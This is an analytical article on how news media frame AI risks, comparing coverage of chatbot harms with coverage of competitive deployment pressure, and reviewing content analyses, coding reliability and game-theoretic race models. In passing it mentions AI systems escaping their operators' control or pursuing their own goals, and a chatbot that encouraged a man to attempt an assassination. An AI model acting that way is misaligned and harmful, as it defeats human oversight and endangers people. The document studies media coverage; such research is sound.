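# How News Media Frame Advanced AI Risks and Systemic Competition

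## What a news frame is, and which AI risks are at issue

Media framing of AI risk is how journalists and news outlets select and arrange what they report about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI): which dangers they cover, what causes they name, whom they hold responsible and which responses they present as sensible. These dangers range from a chatbot giving one person bad medical advice to human extinction. Researchers study framing by sorting large numbers of articles into categories (content analysis), tracking how outlets covered particular stories, interviewing journalists, and running experiments and polls on what readers take away.

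A common complaint about news coverage of AI risks is that stories about odd or harmful chatbots crowd out stories about competitive deployment pressure. This pressure is the incentive for a company or state that builds AI to release its systems early, with less testing, because a rival may release first. Checking the complaint requires a working definition of a frame and some agreement about which risks the news could report.

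### Frames

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives a widely used definition of a term that scholars across the social sciences had been using casually and in different senses. To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In the cold war frame, Entman's example from American foreign news, reporters treated certain civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong and US support for the other side as the remedy.

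Take an invented headline about AI:

> Rogue chatbot told heart patient to stop his pills; maker promises stricter filter

The problem here is that a chatbot gave one patient dangerous advice. The chatbot is also the cause, since "rogue" suggests a machine that departed from what its makers intended. The same word carries a moral judgement against the machine, while the maker is shown favourably, as the one fixing the problem. The remedy is a filter. As Entman notes, one sentence can perform several of the four functions, and many news texts don't perform all of them.

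Now suppose that the maker had cut its safety tests from eight weeks to three because a rival was about to launch. The headline would still be accurate, but a reporter who knew about the schedule could frame the same event differently. The problem would be inadequately tested products reaching patients, the cause would be a race to release, the executives who shortened the tests would be at fault, and the remedy would be a minimum testing period that binds both companies. This is why Entman holds that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. He also warns that scattered contrary facts do not challenge the dominant frame. Mentioning the shortened tests in the nineteenth paragraph would satisfy the usual rules of objectivity, but most readers would still see the story as one about a rogue chatbot.

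Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that wording alone can change people's choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option as 400 certain deaths, 22 percent chose it.

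That is a strong result, but it applies only partly to journalism. The two descriptions of the disease were logically equivalent, whereas two news frames nearly always carry different facts, as the two versions of the chatbot story do. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) complain that many framing studies mix up presentation and content, and that a definition this broad makes "framing" cover most of what people used to call persuasion. If readers of an article about a corporate AI race come away with different opinions from readers of an article about a chatbot, they may have learned different things. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody, because readers bring their own mental categories to what they read.

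Agenda setting is a separate effect, the influence of news on which issues people think important. Scheufele and Tewksbury put the contrast as one between whether we think about an issue and how we think about it. A month of front pages about AI might push it up the list of public worries; whether the worried then picture a defective product or a contest between firms is a matter of framing. (The boundary is in dispute. Maxwell McCombs, who helped found agenda-setting research, later argued that framing is only a refined version of it, and Scheufele and Tewksbury resist the merger.)

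The founding study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who were not firmly committed to a candidate, to name the key issues. They also coded the news that served those voters. The correlation between the emphasis major news items gave each issue and the emphasis voters gave it was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw said that this did not prove an effect, and it covers only a handful of issues in one town. They also found, in a result that bears on AI, that much of the campaign news was about the campaign itself, including who had a chance of winning. Such analysis made up 35 percent of the major coverage of George Wallace, 30 percent for Hubert Humphrey and 25 percent for Richard Nixon.

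Reporting on AI has its own version of this, the competition frame, in which journalists present AI development as a race between companies or countries. This frame is easy to confuse with reporting on competitive deployment pressure. An article about whose model tops the rankings this month uses the competition frame, but it may not mention how the race affects testing.

News frames can also be episodic or thematic. An episodic frame presents an issue through one event or person, while a thematic frame presents it through trends, conditions and causes that span many events. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic news to a telephoto lens and thematic news to a wide-angle one. The terms come from the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who argued in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996) that television's reliance on episodic reports leads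 viewers to blame individuals for problems such as poverty.

News stories can cover both chatbots and competition in either an episodic or a thematic frame. For example, a detailed account of one company's decision to skip a month of tests is an episodic story about competitive pressure, while a statistical overview of how often chatbots give bad medical advice is thematic and may never mention a rival company.

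### Kinds of risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) sorts the dangers by how the harm comes about. At the time, most analysts used two categories, misuse and accident. Misuse is the use of AI for unethical ends, such as faking a politician's voice, automating phishing or steering an explosive drone. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it, is a severe form of accident.

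They object to this pair because both categories tend to draw attention to "the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They add a third category, structure, which covers how technology shapes people's surroundings and incentives, and how those incentives shape technology in turn. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and all at once, and so helped to start and widen a war that few wanted. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. A comparable AI case would be software that tracks submarines and missile launchers so well that a nuclear state starts to doubt it could retaliate after an attack. That state would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis,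 and the resulting war need not involve any AI system.

Structural risk in this sense is close to what other writers call systemic risk, which arises from the way many actors interact and cannot be explained by a single fault or bad actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest testing for it by asking what would happen if one person had behaved better. The danger should fall considerably if it comes from misuse or an accident, but a structural risk stays about the same because somebody else in that position would face the same pressures.

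This division has no separate category for everyday harm to users. Bad medical advice from a chatbot seems to count as an accident, and a scam run with a cloned voice counts as misuse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers then at OpenAI, mentions biased data that distort credit and criminal justice decisions, and driver-assistance features that create new road hazards while reducing others. Such harms are still worth tracking separately in the news because they have identifiable victims whom reporters can interview.

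Risks also differ in scale. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, and it includes extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out. Either can arise from any of the causes above. For example, a released pathogen would be a case of misuse, a runaway system would be an accident, and a nuclear war of the kind just described would be structural. An article can therefore be about catastrophe without being about competition, or the reverse.

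Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of a fatal crash in early 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a person, shows most clearly how much the choice of category matters. Commentators at first blamed the brittle vision systems of such cars, which puts the crash in the accident category. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, so better cameras would not have fixed the problem. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the vehicle look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

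This is a single case, chosen because it illustrates the thesis, and the pressure came from inside the company as well as from the market. It also shows that a structural explanation can still hold individuals responsible, since particular engineers disabled the brake. People disagree about whether the word "structural" encourages readers to excuse those individuals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed this in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about existential risk (x-risk). He observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. In Entman's terms, a reporter who moves from an accident frame to a structural one may explain the cause better but lose the moral judgement.

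### Why a careful company might ship early

Askell and colleagues argue that competition can lead companies to invest less in safety than they would without rivals. In an invented example, two companies, A and B, are about to release similar AI products, and each must decide whether to test longer or ship now. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each company overall.

| | B tests longer | B ships now |
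|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A ships now** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by shipping. If B ships, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by shipping. Shipping is better for A whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both ship and get 2, although both would have preferred the outcome in which both tested and got 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody in it is malicious or incompetent, and if A alone tested because it had a more cautious chief executive, its result would fall from 2 to 1.

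The example leaves out most of what restrains real companies:

- Regulation, liability and reputation. All three can put a price on shipping early. If a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of customers costs the company that ships more than 1, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues doubt that these forces are strong enough in AI, partly because customers cannot easily tell how safe a complex system is, and because a company may never pay for harm to people who are not its customers.
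- Repeated play. Suppose that the companies face the same choice every year, and that each will test for as long as the other does but ship early for good after the first breach. Breaking ranks then gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. Testing is worth it as long as each year counts for more than half as much as the year before it.
- The possibility that being first is not worth much. Askell and colleagues concede this openly: late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the paper is an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. If shipping alone paid 2.5 instead of 4, a company that expected its rival to test would test as well, though one that expected its rival to ship would still ship.

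The table also omits the public, because it counts only the companies' gains and losses. The first set of restraints is weaker between states, because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought that his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage.

The example shows that the pressure is possible and how it would work, but not how strong it is at any actual company. To report that pressure, a journalist needs evidence like what came out about Uber: a disabled brake, a shortened test, a deadline and the reason for it.

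### Two complaints about the news

Critics of AI news can make their strongest case by granting that the chatbot stories are accurate and that the people in them were harmed. They can then argue that the reporting stops too early, because journalists describe only the last step in the chain of causes. Readers conclude that a machine malfunctioned or an engineer was careless, and the proposed remedy is a patch. The incentive to release the product in that state remains, so the next company does the same. When journalists do cover competition, they focus on who is ahead, as they do with elections.

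This argument combines four claims, any of which could be false: that chatbot stories take up a large share of the coverage, that reporters neglect the pressures behind them, that readers come away with the wrong idea of the cause, and that a report explaining those pressures would leave readers better off. The last claim is the easiest to overlook. Askell and colleagues caution that treating companies as driven purely by profit can be self-fulfilling, and something similar could hold for news about a race. Readers who learn that everyone must hurry might conclude that somebody should slow them all down, or that their own side should hurry more.

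The opposite complaint is that the news exaggerates catastrophe. These critics say journalists give warnings of extinction more prominence than the evidence supports, and so give less attention to biased lending decisions and bad medical advice. They add that many of the warnings come from people who build the technology, and that the warnings make their products look more powerful. They consider chatbot stories some of the better journalism about AI because a reporter can check them.

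The two complaints contradict each other less than they seem to, since one is mainly about causes and the other about size. A newspaper could print an extinction warning every week and never report how long anyone had tested an AI system. But both complaints judge coverage as "too much" or "too little", which implies a correct amount. That amount depends on how large each danger is, which counting articles cannot show.

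## Content analyses: which AI risks the news reports

Counting articles can test two of the critics' four claims: that chatbot stories make up a large share of the news about AI risks, and that reporters neglect the competitive pressures behind those risks. The largest counts give little support to the claim about chatbot stories, though their categories do not match that claim well. They cannot test the claim about competitive pressures because the researchers did not report such pressures separately.

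### How researchers count

A content analysis needs a sample of texts and a codebook, which lists and defines the categories. Coders, who may be people or software, decide which categories each text fits. The researchers check how well the coders agree, revise the definitions if agreement is low, and then count the texts in each category.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 40 terms such as "chatbot" and "deepfake", from January 2022 to October 2024. Removing press-release sites and other pages that did not come from known news outlets left 178,172 web addresses. Paywalls and dead links reduced these to 31,252 articles. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to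 pick out the articles that described some effect of an AI system, summarise each harm in one sentence, and put each summary into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. An article counts towards a category if at least one of its harms falls there.

The model found harms in 12,385 articles, and every percentage in the study is a share of those articles. A category at 10 percent therefore makes up about 4 percent of all the AI articles collected.

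Agreement between coders is hardest to achieve for subjects that seldom come up. Suppose that two coders read the same 100 articles and mark the ones that mention extinction risk:

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A marks it** | 5 | 5 |
| **Coder A does not** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 articles out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them marked only 10, and two people who each marked 10 articles at random would also agree most of the time. Both would mark a given article in 1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass over it in 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82 percent agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that the coders achieved:

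kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Content analysts usually aim for about 0.8. If the subject had been common enough for each coder to mark 50 articles, the same ten disagreements would have given a kappa of exactly 0.8. A coder who marked nothing, without reading the articles, would still agree with a careful colleague on 90 of them, but kappa would be 0.

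Both coders in the example would report that 10 percent of the articles mention extinction, but they flagged only five of the same articles. Conclusions about which outlets print extinction stories, or which remedies appear in those stories, could therefore differ considerably depending on whose coding is used.

Labelling by software raises the same problem. A companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), analysed news from 27 countries. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly (0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa). They found 38 existential harms. GPT-4o identified 95 percent of these, but only 75 percent of the harms it labelled existential matched their labels. Those rates imply that it applied the label about 48 times and was right 36 times, so it overcounted by roughly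 a quarter. That is quite good for so rare a subject, and the model did much worse on some others.

### Before ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews early content analyses of AI news and finds that coverage began to climb steeply between 2014 and 2016. Most of these studies, including Chuan, Tsai and Cho's analysis of American newspapers (2019), reported a positive tone. When reporters did write about dangers, they usually wrote about bias and discrimination, lost jobs, loss of control, and catastrophes such as war.

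Ryazanov and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this older work. Several of the most comprehensive studies drew mainly on the New York Times, which many people never read. And the large studies tended to sort articles by topic. In one, software grouped 3,098 articles from four US and UK outlets over 11 years by the words they contained, which yielded "frames" such as AI and healthcare. In Entman's sense these are hardly frames, because a topic leaves open what the problem is and who caused it. (One reporter, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of those articles, so a good deal of "the media's" view of AI was his.)

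*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines newspaper coverage from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded 208 articles with AI as a central topic: 100 from the Wall Street Journal, 60 from the New York Times and 48 from the Washington Post. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46 percent of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37 percent.

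The most common drawback, mentioned in 53 percent of the newspaper articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight came up in 27 percent, bias and inequality in 25 percent, and surveillance or privacy in 20 percent. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few had mentioned a threat to humanity's existence by mid-2022.

Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whom reporters quoted. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, mostly vendors and developers but also university researchers who were building the system themselves. The figure was 46 percent for articles that quoted a mixture of sources, and 12 percent for those that quoted nobody with a stake or nobody at all.

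Vendors may well make coverage more favorable, but the comparison rests on 52 articles in the 71 percent group and 41 in the 12 percent group, and the type of story could explain part of the gap. A reporter covering a product launch will contact the maker, while a columnist criticizing facial recognition may quote nobody. Costs still dominated in 21 percent of the articles where vendors were the only sources, because the journalists supplied the criticism. That share was 38 percent at the New York Times and 7 percent at the Wall Street Journal.

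### What changed when ChatGPT arrived

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues compared coverage in the six months before with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. These include the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, so the sample is closer to what most people read than the samples in older studies.

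Software labeled the situations described in the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. The word "warning", for instance, implies a speaker, a listener and a subject. Linguists also call such a situation a frame, but it is much narrower than a news frame and shows only that a sentence concerns danger, crime, weapons or deception.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent after it. Part of that rise could be because the average article mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times after the launch compared with 8.8 before, which gave it more chances to include such a frame. But danger-related frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, which more mentions of AI alone would not explain. Talk of warnings grew fastest, to about three times its earlier share.

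The share of articles with a danger-related frame rose only moderately, while the total volume grew far more. The sites went from 132 articles a month to 842, and the number with a danger-related frame rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. For agenda setting, that number matters more than the share, because someone who read the news as usual would have encountered AI dangers over seven times as often.

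To find out which dangers these were, two annotators read 400 sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones; the other put it at 31 and 67.5 percent. Most of the growth came from specific uses such as fraud and abuse. Vague threats, in which the reporter mentions "AI risks" without specifying them, roughly doubled, to 28 percent on one annotator's count and 30.5 percent on the other's. The annotators agreed on whether a sentence was negative, neutral or positive more than 75 percent of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, so the individual judgements are shaky, but both annotators saw the same large shift.

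The study shows that the language changed after ChatGPT launched. As Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show that ChatGPT caused every part of the change. It covers only the period up to the end of May 2023.

### Why some researchers find hype and others caution

Vicsek and colleagues conclude that the newspapers they studied did not hype AI. Ryazanov and colleagues report a shift from balance towards alarm within a year of that. Other researchers had long described AI news as hype. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because researchers use both "hype" and "caution" for several different measurements.

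Vicsek and colleagues count coverage as hype only if it combines grand language (a revolution, a discovery on a par with fire) with a rising number of articles. Grand language was rare in 2021–22, usually a sentence or two from somebody in the industry, and the number of articles had fallen since 2019, so by their definition there was no hype. But favourable articles outnumbered unfavourable ones, and a researcher who treated a positive tone as hype could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same 208 articles.

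Negative coverage is just as mixed. It includes a New York Times piece about IBM's Watson, which had fallen far short of the company's promises, and would also include an article about a machine that might wipe out humanity. The Watson reporter thought AI was weaker than advertised, whereas an extinction article is based on the assumption that AI will become enormously powerful. Some scholars call extinction stories "doomsday hype" for that reason, so the same article can count as caution in one study and as hype in another.

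The results also depend heavily on the choice of outlets. Benefits dominated in 58 percent of the AI articles in the Wall Street Journal and 29 percent of those in the Washington Post. The Journal supplied nearly half of the 208 articles, so the overall result is weighted toward its coverage.

### The counts for 2022 to 2024

The two studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos cover the period after ChatGPT's launch far more fully. Adding up the article counts that Allaham and colleagues give for each of the six countries produces these shares:

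| Category | Examples | Share of 12,385 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power, energy use | 36.1% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | fraud, cyberattacks, propaganda | 33.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | biased decisions, hateful content | 20.1% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | unreliable systems, systems that pursue their own goals | 19.1% |
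| Misinformation | false statements that a system produces inadvertently | 19.0% |
| Privacy and security | leaked personal data | 14.9% |
| Human-computer interaction | overreliance, emotional dependence, loss of human agency | 9.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an article can report several kinds of harm. They vary somewhat by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appear in 44.7 percent of the South African articles and 25.2 percent of the Israeli ones, although these are the two smallest samples, with 206 and 266 articles. The sample also leans towards business news. Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider, which can be expected to cover jobs and markets, supplied about a quarter of the US articles.

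That table has no separate category for extinction. A warning that AI will destroy humanity would probably be counted under system safety, failures and limitations, along with reports of chatbots making arithmetic errors. Allaham and colleagues counted existential risks separately in their 27-country study. They found harms in 16,312 articles from the same period, and existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of these. Societal risks (mainly economic harm, deception and political misuse) appeared in 50.6 percent, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent, cognitive risks in 14.2 percent, content safety risks in 8.29 percent and environmental risks in 1.86 percent.

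The 7.24 percent amounts to about 1,180 articles, or under 3 percent of the 42,853 AI articles collected. The definition includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and if the model overcounted here as it did in the test, the true share would be closer to 6 percent. The published instructions for the model also mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because somebody pasted in the definition of another category. Since the model caught nearly all the existential harms in the test, it either had a correct version or relied on the category's name.

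None of these corrections does much to change the conclusion that, through October 2024, catastrophe was a small but regular part of the news about AI harms. Allaham and colleagues say that news media seemed more concerned with tangible, present risks than with what public figures say about superintelligence, and their numbers support this. At least by volume of coverage, this is evidence against the complaint that extinction warnings crowd out everyday harms. It is consistent with the rise in danger language after ChatGPT, because most of that language concerned things like fraud. The data predate the extinction warnings of September 2026, which could have changed the proportions considerably.

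### Do chatbot stories dominate?

Human-computer interaction, the category closest to the chatbot stories that critics commonly complain about, was the smallest in all six countries, ranging from 6.4 percent of articles in Israel to 10.9 percent in the United Kingdom. The two largest categories mostly cover deliberate harms by people and effects on work, wealth and the environment. This is decent evidence against any claim that the press wrote about little except lonely people and their chatbots up to October 2024.

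But a chatbot story may not be placed in that category. The headline about the chatbot that told a heart patient to stop his pills could fit any of three: human-computer interaction, which in the MIT catalogue includes inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency; misinformation, which covers physical harm from false beliefs; or system failures, which covers unreliable performance in critical uses. The model had to choose one category for each harm. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues cite the real case of Sarai, a chatbot that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail to kill the Queen of England, as an example of content safety risks. They separate these from cognitive risks, which cover people's mental health and their overreliance on AI.

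The category also includes stories unrelated to chatbots, such as those about doctors who accept the output of medical software without checking it, and some chatbot stories may fall into other categories. So 9.3 percent is neither a maximum nor a minimum for chatbot stories. The four categories that could plausibly include them (human-computer interaction, misinformation, discrimination and toxicity, and system failures) add up to about 67 percent of articles before removing overlaps. Much of that coverage is about biased mortgage software, faulty facial recognition and similar problems, and nobody can tell from the published figures how much is about chatbots.

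The companion study shows how much the result depends on category definitions. Its cognitive category combines emotional harm and overreliance with the loss of human creativity and authentic relationships, and it reaches 14.2 percent. The two studies had the same researchers, news database and period, but covered different countries.

Several other features of the six-country study limit what it can say about the complaint:

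- GPT-4o did worse on human-computer interaction than on any other category. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that it catches with the share of its labels that are right, was 0.76 there and 0.90 on average. The test used 300 harms, and so small a category probably supplied no more than ten or twenty of them.
- The sample ends in October 2024. Much of the reporting that critics have in mind may be newer than that.
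- Every article has the same weight. McCombs and Shaw coded major news items separately in 1968 because a front-page story and a short item inside the paper do not have the same influence. A few chatbot stories that everybody read could dominate people's picture of AI without making up a large share of the articles.

Researchers could fairly easily do better with existing material. Allaham and colleagues have 36,793 one-sentence summaries of harms, which researchers could search to count the cases in which a chatbot's reply hurt its user.

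### Left and right in the United States

Allaham and colleagues divided the US outlets in the six-country study by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. Right-leaning outlets reported misuse in 43.1 percent of their articles about AI harms, compared with 36.2 percent for left-leaning outlets. They also reported discrimination and toxicity more often (36.1 percent compared with 24.9 percent), but socioeconomic and environmental harms less often (25.7 percent compared with 36.7 percent). Both groups reported misinformation at almost the same rate.

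Right-leaning outlets write more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but they mean something different by it. Their examples included Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of colour, and the worry that ChatGPT's answers might be slanted against conservatives because it learned from Wikipedia. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system matched her to a carjacking suspect. Both kinds of article fall into the same category even though they describe opposite victims and presumably imply opposite remedies, so a count of risks can miss differences in framing.

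The two sides also wrote differently about the safety of AI systems. The left typically complained that the systems are unreliable and their guardrails crude, while the right wrote more about mass harm, extinction and loss of control. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues is consistent with this, though it also covers outlets outside the United States. They found existential risks in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones.

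Some of these groups are too small, or too dominated by a few outlets, to represent a political camp. The US outlets on the right contributed about 460 articles, over 90 percent of them from five websites, including Hot Air and the Daily Caller. Nearly four-fifths of the "right-center" articles came from Forbes and Fortune, so that group's high figure for socioeconomic harms (40.2 percent) probably reflects the interests of business magazines more than those of conservatives. In Oceania, existential risks appeared in 23.1 percent of the articles from right-leaning outlets, but Allaham and colleagues note that such outlets were barely present there, and the figure could be just three articles out of 13.

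### Competitive pressure in the codebooks

The MIT catalogue has a category, "competitive dynamics", that closely matches competitive deployment pressure. It covers developers or states that rush out AI systems for economic or strategic advantage, making unsafe releases more likely. In the six-country study, it falls under socioeconomic and environmental harms, along with concentrated power, inequality and worse jobs, the devaluation of human work, governance failure and environmental damage. Allaham and colleagues report only the total for this group, 36.1 percent, so the share for competitive pressure is unknown and could be close to zero.

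GPT-4o may not have been able to choose the competitive dynamics category. The paper says the model received the catalogue's sub-categories, but the instructions in the appendix contain a different list of 32 labels, which does not include competitive dynamics.

The nearest label on that list is "structure/power", which also appears in the 27-country study. It covers the concentration of AI in a few companies or governments, and the effects on competition, innovation and safety. The concern here is too few rivals, whereas the concern about an AI race is that rivals push each other too hard. Allaham and colleagues found this category in about 1 percent of the harms (466 out of 47,731), but GPT-4o was bad at recognising it. In the test, it caught about six of the 22 cases that people had found, and more than half of the harms it placed in the category belonged elsewhere. The researchers left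 the category out of their main results. They speculate that the emphasis on economic and political risks may reflect talk of a global AI race, but they did not count such talk.

Both studies have a larger problem in their design. The model had to summarise harms that come about "as a result of an AI system, or its use". Suppose a reporter found that the maker of the heart patient's chatbot had cut its tests from eight weeks to three because of a rival. The model would probably write that a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice and leave out the shortened tests, since they are a cause of the harm and not a further harm. Of Entman's four functions of a frame, these studies record the definition of the problem and mostly ignore its cause, the moral judgement and the remedy. They could therefore find few mentions of competitive pressure even if reporters often wrote about it.

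The claim that journalists neglect competitive pressure may still be true. To test it, researchers would need a codebook with a question about causes, such as whether the reporter names a rival's plans as a reason a company or government released a system sooner or tested it less. Two people could answer that about most articles. But as in the example about extinction risk, there may be too few cases to show whether the coders agree. If the answer is yes for 2 percent of articles, a reliability check on 100 of them will contain about two cases. Researchers could instead search for words such as "rival" and "rushed", have two coders read every article the search finds, and then read a random sample of the remaining articles to estimate how many cases the search missed.

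## Content analyses: how the news reports the AI race

Reporters can cover competition in AI by describing who is ahead or by describing the harm that rushing causes. Critics who say that the news neglects competitive pressure want more of the second kind of coverage. Researchers have mostly counted mentions of a race without separating the two kinds, so a high count of "AI race" stories does not show that these critics are wrong.

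### Race as contest, race as cause

Three questions would let coders separate the two:

- Who is racing?
- What do the racers give up to go faster?
- What would change their reason to hurry?

An article that names only the racers presents the race as a contest. If it also reports that they gave up something, such as testing time, because of a rival, it presents the race as a cause. The question about incentives covers remedies, such as a minimum testing period required of every company.

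The April 2018 TechCrunch headline "Zuckerberg Urges Privacy Carve Outs to Compete with China" counts as a headline about companies. Facebook's chief executive had warned that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites the headline. Joel Mathis's *Is China winning the AI race?*, published in The Week, counts as a headline about countries.

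| | TechCrunch headline | The Week headline |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is racing?** | US and Chinese technology companies | China and, by implication, the United States |
| **What do the racers give up?** | Privacy protections | No answer |
| **What would change their reason to hurry?** | No answer | No answer |

The TechCrunch headline is hard to code because Zuckerberg presented the privacy rule as the problem and the exemption as the remedy. A coder might still put it under "race as cause", since it mentions both a safeguard and a rival. A codebook would therefore also have to record whether the reporter treats the loss of the safeguard as a danger or as necessary to keep up.

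Headlines are also too short for a fair test, so coders would need to read the articles. Mathis, for example, goes on to discuss American controls on chip exports, which aim to slow China down. This partly answers the question about incentives, although a slower rival makes the leader safer only if the leader spends the extra time on testing.

### CSET's counts of the competition frame

*Mainframes* (2020), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to count how often articles framed AI as a competition. The researchers searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the defence news site Defense One and the magazine Foreign Affairs. They looked for references to competition, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with this frame grew over the period, but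 their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

They also recorded what each speaker or writer used the frame for. Most used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to motivate a change or mentioned it to criticise it. Both uses were more common in Defense One, which mixes opinion with news, than in Reuters. The people who used the frame to motivate a change came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad.

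Recording the purpose is better than counting phrases, because counting alone would not distinguish a senator who says that America must win the race from an academic who says that there is no race. But none of the three purposes is about safety, so an official who warned that racing leads everybody to skip tests could fall under any of them.

A year later, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 US sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three others:

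| Frame | What it describes | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | a race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | AI replacing human labour | 688 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creating enormous wealth | 670 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | weapons that pick and attack targets unsupervised | 480 | 0.2% | 2015 |

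The competition frame was the most common of the four. In 2020 it occurred 728 times, almost as often as the other three combined (734). In 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was seeking press coverage, the Killer Robots frame appeared in nearly as large a share of AI articles as the competition frame.

Only 2.6 percent of the AI articles used any of the four frames, though. Imbrie and colleagues put this down to the many financial reports, advertisements and passing mentions that carry no commentary on AI. Part of the reason may be how they searched. To count as competition, an article had to mention AI within 20 characters of a word such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race". Consider an invented sentence:

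> The company cut testing of its AI model from eight weeks to three because a rival was about to launch.

The search would miss this example because more than 40 characters separate "AI" from "rival", but it would always catch "the AI arms race". The method therefore favours stock phrases typical of contest stories over the detail that a story about causes would need.

Imbrie and colleagues checked for misses by reading a sample of 250 articles, and found "only six" (2.4 percent) that the search should have caught. But about 122,000 AI articles had no detected frame. If the sample represents them, the search missed roughly 2,900 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. With so small a sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000. The percentages for the frames are therefore probably too low, though their ranking may well be unaffected, since the misses could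 be spread evenly.

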